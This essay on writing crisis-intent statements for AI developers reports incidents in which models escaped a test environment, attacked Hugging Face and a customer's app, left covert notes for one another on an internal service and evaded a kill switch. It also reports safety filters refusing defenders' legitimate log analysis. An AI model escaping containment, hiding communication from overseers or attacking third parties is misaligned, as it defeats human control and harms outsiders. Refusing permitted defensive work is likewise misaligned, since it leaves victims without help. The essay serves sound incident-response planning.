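For governments, the conflict is between public safety and national advantage. A ministry's duty officer might have the power to shut down a domestic model that the intelligence agencies also use, or that a foreign competitor has nearly matched. The state also has economic interests at stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which contains the safety conditions discussed below, opens with recitals about thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year of economic impact. Those recitals don't weaken the conditions, but they show that the official overseeing OpenAI's safety works for a state that profits from OpenAI's growth.

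Governments know how to write this kind of ranking. In 2017 the US government published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which agencies use to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it secret for spying. The charter gives priority to the public's interest in secure systems, and agencies are supposed to disclose a flaw unless they can demonstrate an overriding interest in using it. A board still weighs individual cases, so a duty officer would need a version of the ranking that works when the board can't meet.

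### Dueling priorities

Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, and Lieutenant Colonel Tom Gaines, a US Army signal officer, wrote a guide for West Point's Modern War Institute on what to do when communications fail. They recommend that a commander's intent consist of one critical action and one reason for it. Their example is an order to take a hill to provide cover for a unit below.

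The order "Take that hill, and don't lose any soldiers" breaks their rule. They call this "dueling priorities", meaning two stories that pose as one, and they think such orders confuse subordinates and let commanders shift the liability. They recommend a strict ranking, and which aim comes first matters a great deal. A squad leader under machine-gun fire who is told "Take that hill, with as little loss of life as possible" should look for a safer approach and then keep going, while one who is told "Don't lose any soldiers, but take that hill if you can" should pull back. A commander who gave either order would probably feel that it covered both aims.

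The reason serves the same function as the purpose in the Army's definition, so a leader who sees that the unit below has moved on does not need to take any hill.

The researcher on duty would read a ranked order in the same way. "Finish the run, as safely as you can" suggests adding another monitor and carrying on, whereas "Keep the model under control, and finish the run if you can" suggests a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's older safety policy, uses similar wording when it says that its Safety Advisory Group should recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating the risks". A careful reader would see that this puts mitigating the risks ahead of avoiding disruption, but a tired one could easily take it the other way round.

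Fletcher and Gaines, who studied special-operations teams, report testing their method in trials with soldiers and civilians but give no results. Their explanation of why it works also relies on large claims about evolution and the leadership instinct. The advice about ranking does not depend on the trials or the explanation, because the two orders about the hill are enough to support it.

A strict ranking is too strong if taken literally. Philosophers call it a lexical ordering, in which the second aim matters only when the options are equal on the first. A squad that may not risk a single soldier will never take a defended hill, and if its priorities are reversed, it will keep attacking whatever the casualties. A company that put safety above service this strictly would shut down its models at every alert. Leaders usually mean that safety takes priority once the danger passes some threshold,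 and they have to write down the threshold as well as the ranking.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI ranks these aims more formally than any other developer. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public aim, and its original nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's agreement requires the corporation's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitment.

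For directors, this rule settles the conflict between safety and revenue, but it does much less to resolve the one between safety and staying ahead of competitors. A director who wants to keep training can argue, without mentioning profit, that humanity will be better off if OpenAI develops advanced AI first. The rule allows this argument because it is about the mission.

Much then depends on how the mission is worded. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that in 2024 OpenAI cut nearly all of the statement, leaving one sentence about benefiting all of humanity and no mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" as part of its move to a for-profit structure. The Delaware Department of Justice, however, describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution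 of AGI, so a director arguing for a halt would do better to quote that description.

#### Who decides that an issue is about safety

The mission-only rule applies only once someone has classified a question as one of safety or security. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, interprets the agreement as covering every decision of the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. That committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. But its members are part-time directors who can decide only the questions brought to them. The coalition also regretted that the rule does not explicitly extend to matters such as lobbying, where commercial interests may conflict with the mission. In a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed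 how it interprets "safety and security".

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a model's delay and had met no pushback. Both requests concerned releases, which had presumably already been labelled as safety questions when they reached the committee.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain lays out the sequence of decisions. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by the models to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The agents then got back onto the internet and spent a weekend attacking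 Hugging Face.

Nobody outside the company knows whether the responders considered deadlines or money. They may simply have misjudged a technical nuisance. Either way, an intent statement is meant to guide decisions like this one. The mission-only rule was written for directors, but responders and evaluation staff made the decision. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier failures, and it rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule. The California Attorney General's office is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned campaign page.

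OpenAI could extend the rule to its staff in a sentence or two, telling them to treat a question as a safety question whenever they are unsure, and to ignore revenue, release dates and rivals until someone with authority has answered it. The company would sometimes halt work unnecessarily. But without this instruction, the staff who see a problem first would have no guidance on which aim takes priority.

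### The promise to step aside

The Charter contains probably the most radical ranking any developer has published. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI makes this promise because it fears a race, and it adds that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI.

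Whether the promise still holds is disputed. Euronews (2026) compared the Charter with a new set of principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026, and reported that the company would no longer step aside. The new document, *Our principles*, says OpenAI can imagine periods when it has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". This openly acknowledges that the company's aims conflict, but gives staff no general ranking of them. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 with the clause intact, as Not For Private Gain confirmed, and the California agreement obliges the corporation to publish it. But OpenAI has given little public indication of what it thinks the promise now requires.

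Its legal force is also doubtful. The Delaware attorney general's office regarded the Charter as one of its key concessions, but Not For Private Gain argued that the clause would bind the corporation only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation, which it had not done.

Even if OpenAI sincerely meant its pledge to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and start assisting it, it might never invoke it. OpenAI judges for itself which rivals are value-aligned and how close they are. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2026 that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If that forecast is roughly right, at least one rival probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, so the pledge's typical trigger may already be met. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the rival is careful enough and whether it is ahead,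 and a company in the middle of a race has a strong incentive to answer no to both.

OpenAI has put in writing that it would rather see AGI go well in someone else's hands than win a dangerous race. Staff on a night shift can't follow this clause as an instruction, because they can't hand the company's research to a competitor, but they can infer from it that safety ranks above winning. A researcher who gives up a day of the company's lead to keep a model under control can reasonably cite it.

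### When a rival releases a risky model

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause that points in a different direction. A rival might release a system with dangerous capabilities and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. In that case OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area, once it has rigorously confirmed what happened, but only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
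- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate that claim.

OpenAI argues that the rival's release raises the risk for everybody and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, another company's strict refusals prevent fewer attacks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as a way to respond to shifts in the frontier landscape. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the parts of the framework that drew criticism.

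OpenAI wrote the third condition to prevent a race to the bottom, and it partly succeeds. Two companies that both follow the clause cannot keep lowering each other's safeguards, because each may relax only towards a rival whose safeguards are weaker than its own, and must stop before reaching that rival's level. But if a third company has almost no safeguards, everyone else may relax until they are just above it, so the least careful developer in effect sets the standard for all of them. The main protection against this is the first condition, which OpenAI applies to itself. That condition is also easy to satisfy after a rival's release, since one more risky model adds little risk once the first is out.

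The clause concerns a deliberate change of policy, but an engineer who hears overnight that a competitor has released something dangerous might conclude that the rules have loosened. To prevent this, an intent statement should make clear to staff that only named executives may lower a safeguard in response to a rival's actions.

The clause may not survive in its present form. When OpenAI published its newer framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain noted that, as of September, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although the company had announced in August that it would. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

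### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic once had the clearest written rule in the industry for putting safety above staying ahead of competitors. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause training more powerful models if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

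On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer included the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation.

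The argument about the six-month pause may well be correct. If the careful company stops alone and the careless ones carry on, the world may gain nothing from the sacrifice. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely instead on arguments that seemed reasonable to Anthropic. Both points can be right, since dropping a commitment that was bad strategy can still leave outsiders and staff with nothing firm to rely on.

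Leaders write a priority rule before a crisis for much the same reason that Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. He knew that once he heard the sirens he would want to steer for the rocks, and that his reasons would seem excellent at the time. This makes the mast an odd comparison for a member of Anthropic's board to have chosen when writing that the company should avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

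Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, appears to be the latest. Like version 3.0, it has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so the company's safety policy formally addresses rivals' conduct.

The companies' next actions did not match their documents. In August 2026 Anthropic argued, citing a 186-page report, that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Days later OpenAI, traditionally the less cautious of the two, paused some of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip".

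OpenAI's decision to stop suggests that written commitments can make a difference, since the company was following its written rule for models at the Critical level, which requires a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its incentives also favoured stopping. Its models had just broken into another company, and several safety leaders had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed them if OpenAI had not stopped. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift towards safety to involve some sacrifice, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

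Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August, after announcing new safeguards but before writing them into the framework, which was supposed to contain the standard for a Critical model. The rule had been firm enough to trigger a pause, but it was too vague to determine when training should resume.

Both companies now treat the incentives as the larger problem. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reported that Altman told staff OpenAI might slow down and that he hoped rivals would do the same, although an agreement between them could run into antitrust law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading developers and government measures that "shift incentives". An intent statement cannot provide either of these, and can only keep competitive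 pressure out of decisions that last a few hours.

### The Credo and the Tylenol poisonings

Older industries have had longer to find out whether companies keep to their ranked aims in an emergency. One well-known ranking is the Credo that Robert Wood Johnson, chairman of the American health-care company Johnson & Johnson, wrote in 1943. He ranked the company's responsibilities, starting with the doctors, nurses, patients and parents who use its products, followed by its employees and then the communities it works in. Stockholders came last, on the theory that they would earn a fair return if the company looked after everybody else.

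At the end of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson stopped its advertising, warned the public and recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, at a cost of more than $100 million. James Burke, the chief executive, gave much of the credit to the Credo. In the 1970s, he had made senior managers debate whether to live by the document or take it off the wall. Burke also said that federal officials had advised him against a nationwide recall.

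The case does not prove that the company's statement of purpose worked, although business schools have usually taught it that way ever since. Johnson & Johnson at first recalled only particular batches, and extended the recall nationwide about a week after the first deaths, following a copycat poisoning in California. By then Tylenol's market share had fallen from more than a third to less than a tenth. A recall was expensive, but the company had few sales left to lose and a valuable brand to save, and it won back most of its customers within about a year. Putting patients first and protecting the stockholders required the same action, so nobody can tell which aim the company was following. It then went back to selling capsules, in tamper-resistant packaging, and stopped only in 1986, after another poisoned capsule killed a woman in New York State.

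The case also says little about staff out of contact. Burke and his colleagues made the decisions themselves, over several days.

The company's later record is a better test, because the incentives changed while the Credo's ranking of aims stayed the same. In 2009 a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, McNeil, had a batch of the painkiller Motrin that might not dissolve properly. Instead of announcing a recall, it hired contractors to buy up the packets from shops. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay more than $2.2 billion to settle American allegations that included promoting an antipsychotic drug for unapproved uses. In 2015 McNeil pleaded guilty to a federal charge over children's medicines containing metal particles. In 2018 Reuters reported, from internal documents, that the company had known for decades of tests that found small amounts of asbestos in its talc. Johnson & Johnson denies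 that its talc was unsafe.

In 1982 the harm was public and sudden, and a stranger had caused it. In the later cases the harm was slow or uncertain, the company was responsible, and admitting it would have cost money. Those are the cases in which a ranking most needs to affect decisions, and the Credo did not affect them enough. An AI developer's emergency could easily resemble the later cases, because the model would be the company's own and perhaps nobody outside would know about the problem in the first hours.

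### Stop-work authority on Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people. Both companies had a rule that went further than the Credo because it applied to even the most junior worker. Anyone aboard who thought a job was unsafe had the authority and the duty to stop it.

That evening the crew were testing whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold back oil and gas. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for it to rise again, which would mean that something was leaking in. The gauge on the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, but a second line into the well showed no flow. One of the senior drillers attributed the high reading to a "bladder effect", an explanation that experts later rejected. The crew and BP's representatives took the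 lack of flow in the second line as a sign that the test had succeeded, and went on to remove the heavy drilling mud that was holding the well closed. Federal investigators later listed the failure to stop work after several warnings among the contributing causes of the blowout.

The incentives all favoured carrying on. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. In a survey of Transocean crews the month before the disaster, nearly half the workers thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. President Obama's commission found that many of the decisions that raised the risk also saved the companies time and money, whether or not that was the purpose. It did not show that anyone knowingly traded safety for money.

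But a worker who ranked safety far above the schedule might have carried on too. To use the authority, somebody had to decide that the pressure reading was dangerous while more experienced people were attributing it to a harmless "bladder effect". The mission-only rule has the same difficulty. The companies had ranked safety first without settling what counted as a safety problem or who had to prove it. By the industry's usual statistics the rig was very safe, and executives were visiting that day partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. A rule that put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to proceed might have helped, but only if the bladder effect explanation was not accepted as proof.

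Once the rig was on fire, nobody needed to classify the situation. Christopher Pleasant, who was in charge of the seabed equipment, went to the bridge to disconnect the rig from the well. He later testified that the captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. Pleasant said he pressed the button anyway, but by then the disconnect no longer worked.

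## Setting key priorities and limits on what staff may do

In an AI emergency, one action seldom serves every goal, whereas disconnecting a burning drilling rig from its well serves the crew, the sea and the company. Cutting the network link would protect the model's weights but harm the hospitals, and wiping the agent's machine would stop the agent but destroy the record of what it had done. The engineer on call needs to know which results the leaders care about most, and which actions they would reject even for a good cause.

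### Priorities and tasks

A task list for the engineer that night might include paging the security lead, revoking the agent's credentials and copying its disk. Each item is a method for one person to follow, so the list is little use if the agent has already made itself new credentials. A key priority is a result for the whole organisation to achieve, such as keeping the weights inside the network. That priority still applies when revoking the credentials no longer works, and it guides the network team and the lawyers as well as the engineer.

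Staff may ask for the task list anyway. Stewart warns that people expect and prefer detailed direction, especially when the risk is high, unless careful training has taught them otherwise. Leaders can put that detail in the incident plan, where there is room for it.

Six priorities come up in almost any AI emergency. A developer might rank them like this:

1. Protect life, because nobody can make good a death.
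2. Stop the harm spreading, because each new system it reaches makes the rest harder to contain.
3. Keep the model secure, because nobody can recall copied weights.
4. Warn those affected, because they can't protect themselves from something they don't know about.
5. Preserve evidence, because without it nobody can tell whether the danger has passed.
6. Keep other services running, because customers rely on them.

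Services that keep people alive fall under the first priority, so only "other" services come last. A ministry would need a different order because it holds no model weights and must keep water and power running for everyone.

### Where two priorities collide

Six priorities make fifteen pairs, and most of the pairs rarely conflict. Warning a bank takes nothing from a patient.

Stopping the harm can conflict with preserving evidence, as it did before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal software service that they crashed on 4 July. The security team blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the notes. The people leading the response did not know that the models were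 using the service as a message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The models had built a new message board by 8 July.

Some evidence survived the rebuild, since OpenAI could later quote the models' recorded reasoning from as early as May. But a responder who copied the old service before rebuilding it might have read the notes and realised that the models were cooperating. The service was already down, so copying it would have caused little further disruption. Preserving evidence can be less urgent than stopping the harm but still take priority over a tidy repair. Staff should save a copy before starting repairs unless the harm continues while they do it.

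Cutting the link to stop the file transfer would protect the model but could endanger hospital patients. Someone who read the list of priorities literally would always leave the link up for the patients. But a stolen model might also lead to deaths, though later and less certainly, so an engineer could defend either choice as putting life first. Leaders can settle most of this before the emergency by finding out which hospitals depend on the service and whether they could manage a night without it. If they all could, the engineer can cut the link and call them. If one could not, an ordinary outage would also put it at risk, so the leaders should help it arrange a fallback now.

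A warning can undermine security if it goes out over a chat system that an intruder is reading, or if it explains a flaw to attackers who had not found it. Staff can usually avoid both problems by calling the people affected on a separate line and leaving out the technical details. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face whose models had attacked it. By OpenAI's account, this was mostly because it did not connect its own investigation to the attack until 20 July. A priority on warning would not have helped much there. Such a priority matters more when staff know something but doubt that it is serious enough to pass on. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports a case in which OpenAI did warn the federal agencies involved, although no private information appeared to have leaked.

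When a government's priority is to protect life, the measures it takes to contain an AI system can themselves endanger lives. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks, computing clusters and robots more widely. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which would disrupt medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for cases where humanity faces imminent disempowerment, and would require very strong evidence and authorisation at the highest political level.

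No ranking helps a duty officer make that choice, because lives are at stake on both sides. The best a statement can do is take the choice away from the officer. Gruetzemacher suggests in a footnote that protocols may be needed for defaulting to such a shutdown when nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. That seems dangerous, because the power could then be turned off just because the phone network had failed.

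### Limits

Staff who follow a procedure stay within their leaders' limits without having to think about them, because whoever wrote the procedure left out the unacceptable steps. When they improvise, they lose that protection. Their urgent purpose seems to justify strong measures, and nobody is there to rule any out.

In Pigeau and McCann's model, which Stewart explains, a large cube represents every possible response to a problem. A much smaller cube inside it holds the responses that are legal, ethical and professional. The commander's intent is a still smaller region within that cube, and it contains several acceptable solutions. Army officers learn the legal, ethical and professional limits over a whole career, so their commanders can often leave anti-goals unwritten. Engineers at AI companies have no settled professional code for a model that escapes, so their leaders have to write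 down more of the limits.

#### No irreversible step when a reversible one would do

Staff can later reverse a decision to pause a training run, isolate a machine or suspend an account, but not a decision to delete a model, wipe a disk or publish an exploit. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had driven the attack. Deleting them would have stopped the model just as well, but nobody could then have run it again to study why it had behaved that way.

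Staff could easily misread this limit as a reason to do nothing, but waiting can also have irreversible results, as it would with the file transfer. Even a reversible step can have permanent effects. For example, a patient may die before a hospital's service is restored. Leaders should therefore word the limit to cover results as well as actions.

Staff who may stop something should not always be free to restart it. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting faster than anyone can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly. An AI system that is working against its operators calls for measures that people impose deliberately and keep in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. If they lift the measures early, they will face the same threat again, and the system may have hidden copies of itself. The engineer at two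 in the morning can't tell which of the two is happening, which is a good reason to reserve the restart for somebody more senior. That person will need conditions for resuming work, and these belong in the end state. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

#### No concealment from the authorities

Staff may tell a regulator that they do not yet know what happened, but they may not delete logs, change the timeline or describe a suspected escape as routine maintenance. These limits must also apply to managers. If the head of security tells an engineer to keep quiet, the engineer needs a written rule from more senior leadership that forbids such an order. A confidential way to report outside the company would also help, and Somani and colleagues ask governments to set up disclosure channels and protect developers' employees who use them.

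#### No use of the model against third parties

Suppose the engineer traces the file to a rented server abroad. The company's best model could perhaps break into the server and delete the copy. But the server may be rented by someone whose account the thief has hijacked. In July, OpenAI's models took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform, and used it as a base for later attacks. A victim who struck back at the apparent source would have hit that customer. Staff would also be ordering a model to attack outsiders when they have reason to doubt whether the company's models are under control.

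### When a limit forbids the one action that works

Hugging Face's security team met a limit of this kind while responding to the July attack. It tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record. Tom's Hardware identified the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, but the next victim may not have an alternative.

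In a more extreme example, Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI that would pursue a rogue system across the machines where it had spread, and notes that the pursuing AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target to be effective. A ban on using models against third parties would forbid this even if it were the only remedy left.

One reason to keep a limit even when breaking it seems to be the only option is that staff in a crisis can rarely tell whether an action is the only one that would work or just the only one they have thought of. Frightened people will believe the first far more often than it is true. In a few cases a limit will block the only action that would have worked, but in many more it will prevent a mistake. Leaders should say openly that they accept this trade-off.

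Limits also differ in how much they could hamper an emergency response. It is hard to think of an emergency that staff could resolve only by deceiving the government, so the limit on concealment can be absolute. The limit on attacking third parties could hamper a response more, but a company that needs an exception can ask a government, which has agencies with legal authority to carry out such operations. The limit on irreversible steps needs no separate exception, because it applies only when a reversible step would do.

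Another precaution, suggested by Hugging Face's trouble, is to give the reason for every limit. The filters could not tell carrying out an attack from studying one. A person who has read "do not use our models against third parties, because we may hit the innocent and lose control of the model" can see at once that reading the victim's own logs is allowed.

### A default action, with numbers

For an AI developer the obvious default action is to halt whatever looks dangerous, and a short calculation shows when that is sensible.

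Let *C* be the cost of halting, which the company pays whether or not the danger is real. Let *L* be the harm if the danger is real and nobody halts, and let *e* be the share of that harm that a halt would avert. If the probability of real danger is *p*, halting averts *p* × *e* × *L* on average. Halting is worth it when this exceeds *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a halt costs $20 million and would avert half of a $2 billion harm. The threshold for halting is then a 2% chance that the alarm is real ($20 million divided by $1 billion), so the engineer should halt even when the alarm is 97% likely to be false.

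#### Frequent false alarms

Now suppose the company gets 200 such alarms for every real emergency. Each alarm then has a 0.5% chance of being real, which is below the threshold. Halting every time would cost $4 billion to avert $1 billion of harm. The break-even point is 50 alarms for each real emergency.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that false alarms also erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. If repeated halts drive away customers and double *C*, the threshold rises to 4%.

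The best remedy is usually to look for another sign. Suppose an agent is 20 times as likely to switch off its own logging in a real emergency as in a false alarm. Seeing this would raise the chance of a real emergency from 0.5% to about 9%, well above the threshold. The engineer has seen this, along with a large file being sent to an unknown address.

#### Halts that do harm or do not work

A halt that cuts off hospitals costs far more than $20 million. A halt that disables a model while defenders are using it against a real attack may also make that attack worse. In June 2026, US export controls kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware, so defenders can't assume that the model they rely on will be available.

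Halts can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment in September. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that by November OpenAI had a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

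The following figures are again illustrative.

| Situation | Cost of halting | Harm averted if the danger is real | Halt when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| The halt works half as well | $20 million | $500 million | 4% |
| The halt also disrupts hospitals | $200 million | $1 billion | 20% |
| The halt disrupts hospitals and hampers defenders | $200 million | $700 million | 29% |
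| Staff suspend only the agent's account and machine | $1 million | $800 million | 0.1% |

If hampering the defenders did more than $1 billion of extra damage, no probability would justify the halt. (Putting patients and servers on the same scale of dollars is crude, and leaders may prefer to set a separate limit for risks to life.)

The last row matters most for the wording of a default. Suspending one account is worth doing on almost any suspicion. Once the engineer has done that, a full shutdown should be judged only by what it adds. In the starting case, it would cost another $19 million and avert another $200 million in losses, so it would be worth doing only at a probability of about 10% or more. In the case with the hospitals, it would be worth doing only at near certainty. The default should therefore be to stop the narrowest thing that would end the danger, and to widen the stop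 only if the danger continues. Gruetzemacher adds that a compromised circuit breaker should default to disconnection rather than continued operation. If an agent has tampered with its own logs, that is a reason to cut off more than its account.

#### Halting now or checking first

The formula assumes that staff must halt now or not at all, but they can often investigate first. In the starting case, suppose that half an hour of checking would reliably show whether the alarm was real, but the delay would reduce the share of harm averted from 50% to 45%. Halting at once is then better than checking first only if the probability of danger is above about 17%. If the file will be gone in ten minutes, checking first averts no harm, and the threshold drops back to 2%.

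Delay can do more harm than it seems to at the time. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that a week after OpenAI let its models' run continue in June, the agents had a permanent account and scripts that ran commands as Artifactory itself. Stopping them a week earlier would have taken less work.

#### How far to trust the figures

Nobody knows *L* to within a factor of ten. The threshold would be 20% if the harm were $200 million and 0.2% if it were $20 billion. If *L* were large enough, the formula would justify halting at every alarm. The calculation is more useful for comparing options than for setting a threshold, and it strongly supports narrow stops however large *L* is.

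Nobody can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance in the middle of the night, so leaders should do the arithmetic in advance and give staff the result as a sentence. For example, leaders might write that they would accept dozens of needless pauses to prevent one theft, but would not cut off a hospital on suspicion alone.

### What to decide before the first 72 hours

The decisions change over the first three days of an incident. In the first few hours, staff contain the event and preserve the records, usually before anyone can explain what happened. Over the next day or so, investigators must determine the cause and course of events, while the company that holds most of the evidence also has the strongest motive to reach a reassuring conclusion. By the third day, officials may have to decide what burdens the public should bear, and someone must make a public statement.

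An intent statement matters most in the first few hours, but it can also protect later work by telling staff to record what they saw separately from what they think it means. If an engineer writes "suspected backup" in the log, the next shift may stop investigating.

Much of the recent literature concerns coordination between organisations. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how everyone should coordinate when it fails, so the important conversations would first happen during a crisis. Mengesha proposes a registry of scenarios maintained by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan in advance, stating the threshold for acting, the actions they would take and the resources behind them. They would also disclose how they would reason from a warning to a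 decision, including the trade-offs they are willing to make.

Coordination can lower the threshold by raising *e*. If a thief runs the stolen model on a cloud provider's machines, the developer can shut down everything it owns and achieve very little. A prior agreement that the provider will act on the developer's call might raise *e* from 0.5 to 0.8, which would lower the threshold in the starting case from 2% to 1.25%.

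*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5 so that engineers and executives can agree on responses before a threshold is crossed. Level 1 means that warning signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and level 5 means that control mechanisms have fundamentally failed. Much of the scale measures how common the signs are across many deployments, so it is a poor guide to a single alert. The paper's seven indicators are more useful to the engineer, and staff could use them as a list of further signs to look for. They include deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, which covers copying data out to establish a lasting foothold.

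Chatham House recommends preparing crisis agreements with a fixed core and interchangeable parts that officials can fit to the event. A company can use the same division, with the intent statement as the fixed core and contact lists and technical thresholds in annexes that staff update more often.

| Decision to make in advance | Who recommends it | Can a short statement carry it? |
|---|---|---|
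| Which errors the leaders would rather risk | Mengesha, as part of disclosing trade-offs | Yes, in a sentence |
| Who may stop a run and who may restart it | OpenAI | Yes, by role |
| What level of warning triggers which response | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Only the default action, with the levels in an annex |
| How to contain a system quickly and flexibly | Somani and colleagues | Only the preference for narrow, reversible steps |
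| Emergency channels between companies and governments | Chatham House | Only the duty to use them |
| Emergency powers, with judicial limits and transparency | Chatham House | No, this needs legislation |
| What other organisations will do | Mengesha | No, this needs an exchange of plans |

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file detailed plans that they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out, and that filing them could create false confidence. Intent statements could be abused in the same way. The developer should share its priorities and limits widely. A cloud provider, for example, needs to know that the developer may call at night and ask it to shut down a customer. But the developer should keep the exact thresholds private, because an attacker or a model that had read them could stay just below them.

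## Defining an acceptable end state

Suppose the engineer cuts the network link at ten past two, when 70% of the file has been transferred. The default action covers only how to begin, so the engineer still has to decide when to finish. Suspending the agent's account might be enough. Shutting down the whole cluster would be safer, and shutting down every data centre the company owns would be safer still.

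Staff need a defined end state to know when to stop. Without one, they might go home when the alarm clears, although the agent still has a second account, or keep shutting down healthy systems because nobody dares to declare the incident over. Staff also need the end state when they can achieve only part of what the leaders want. By half past two, the engineer might have to choose between reopening a narrow connection for the hospitals, which the agent could find, and leaving everything closed while the hospitals rely on their fallbacks.

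### Desired, least acceptable and normal

The desired end state is what the leaders hope to find when they wake up. Here, that would be all the weights still inside the network, the agent's machine isolated with its disk intact, and no hospital having noticed anything, but this is already impossible at ten past two.

The least acceptable end state is the worst situation in which staff may stop and wait. For the engineer, it might be that the transfer has ended, the agent can't reach anything beyond its own machine, every hospital has its service or a working fallback, the records survive, and somebody in government knows that part of a model may be gone.

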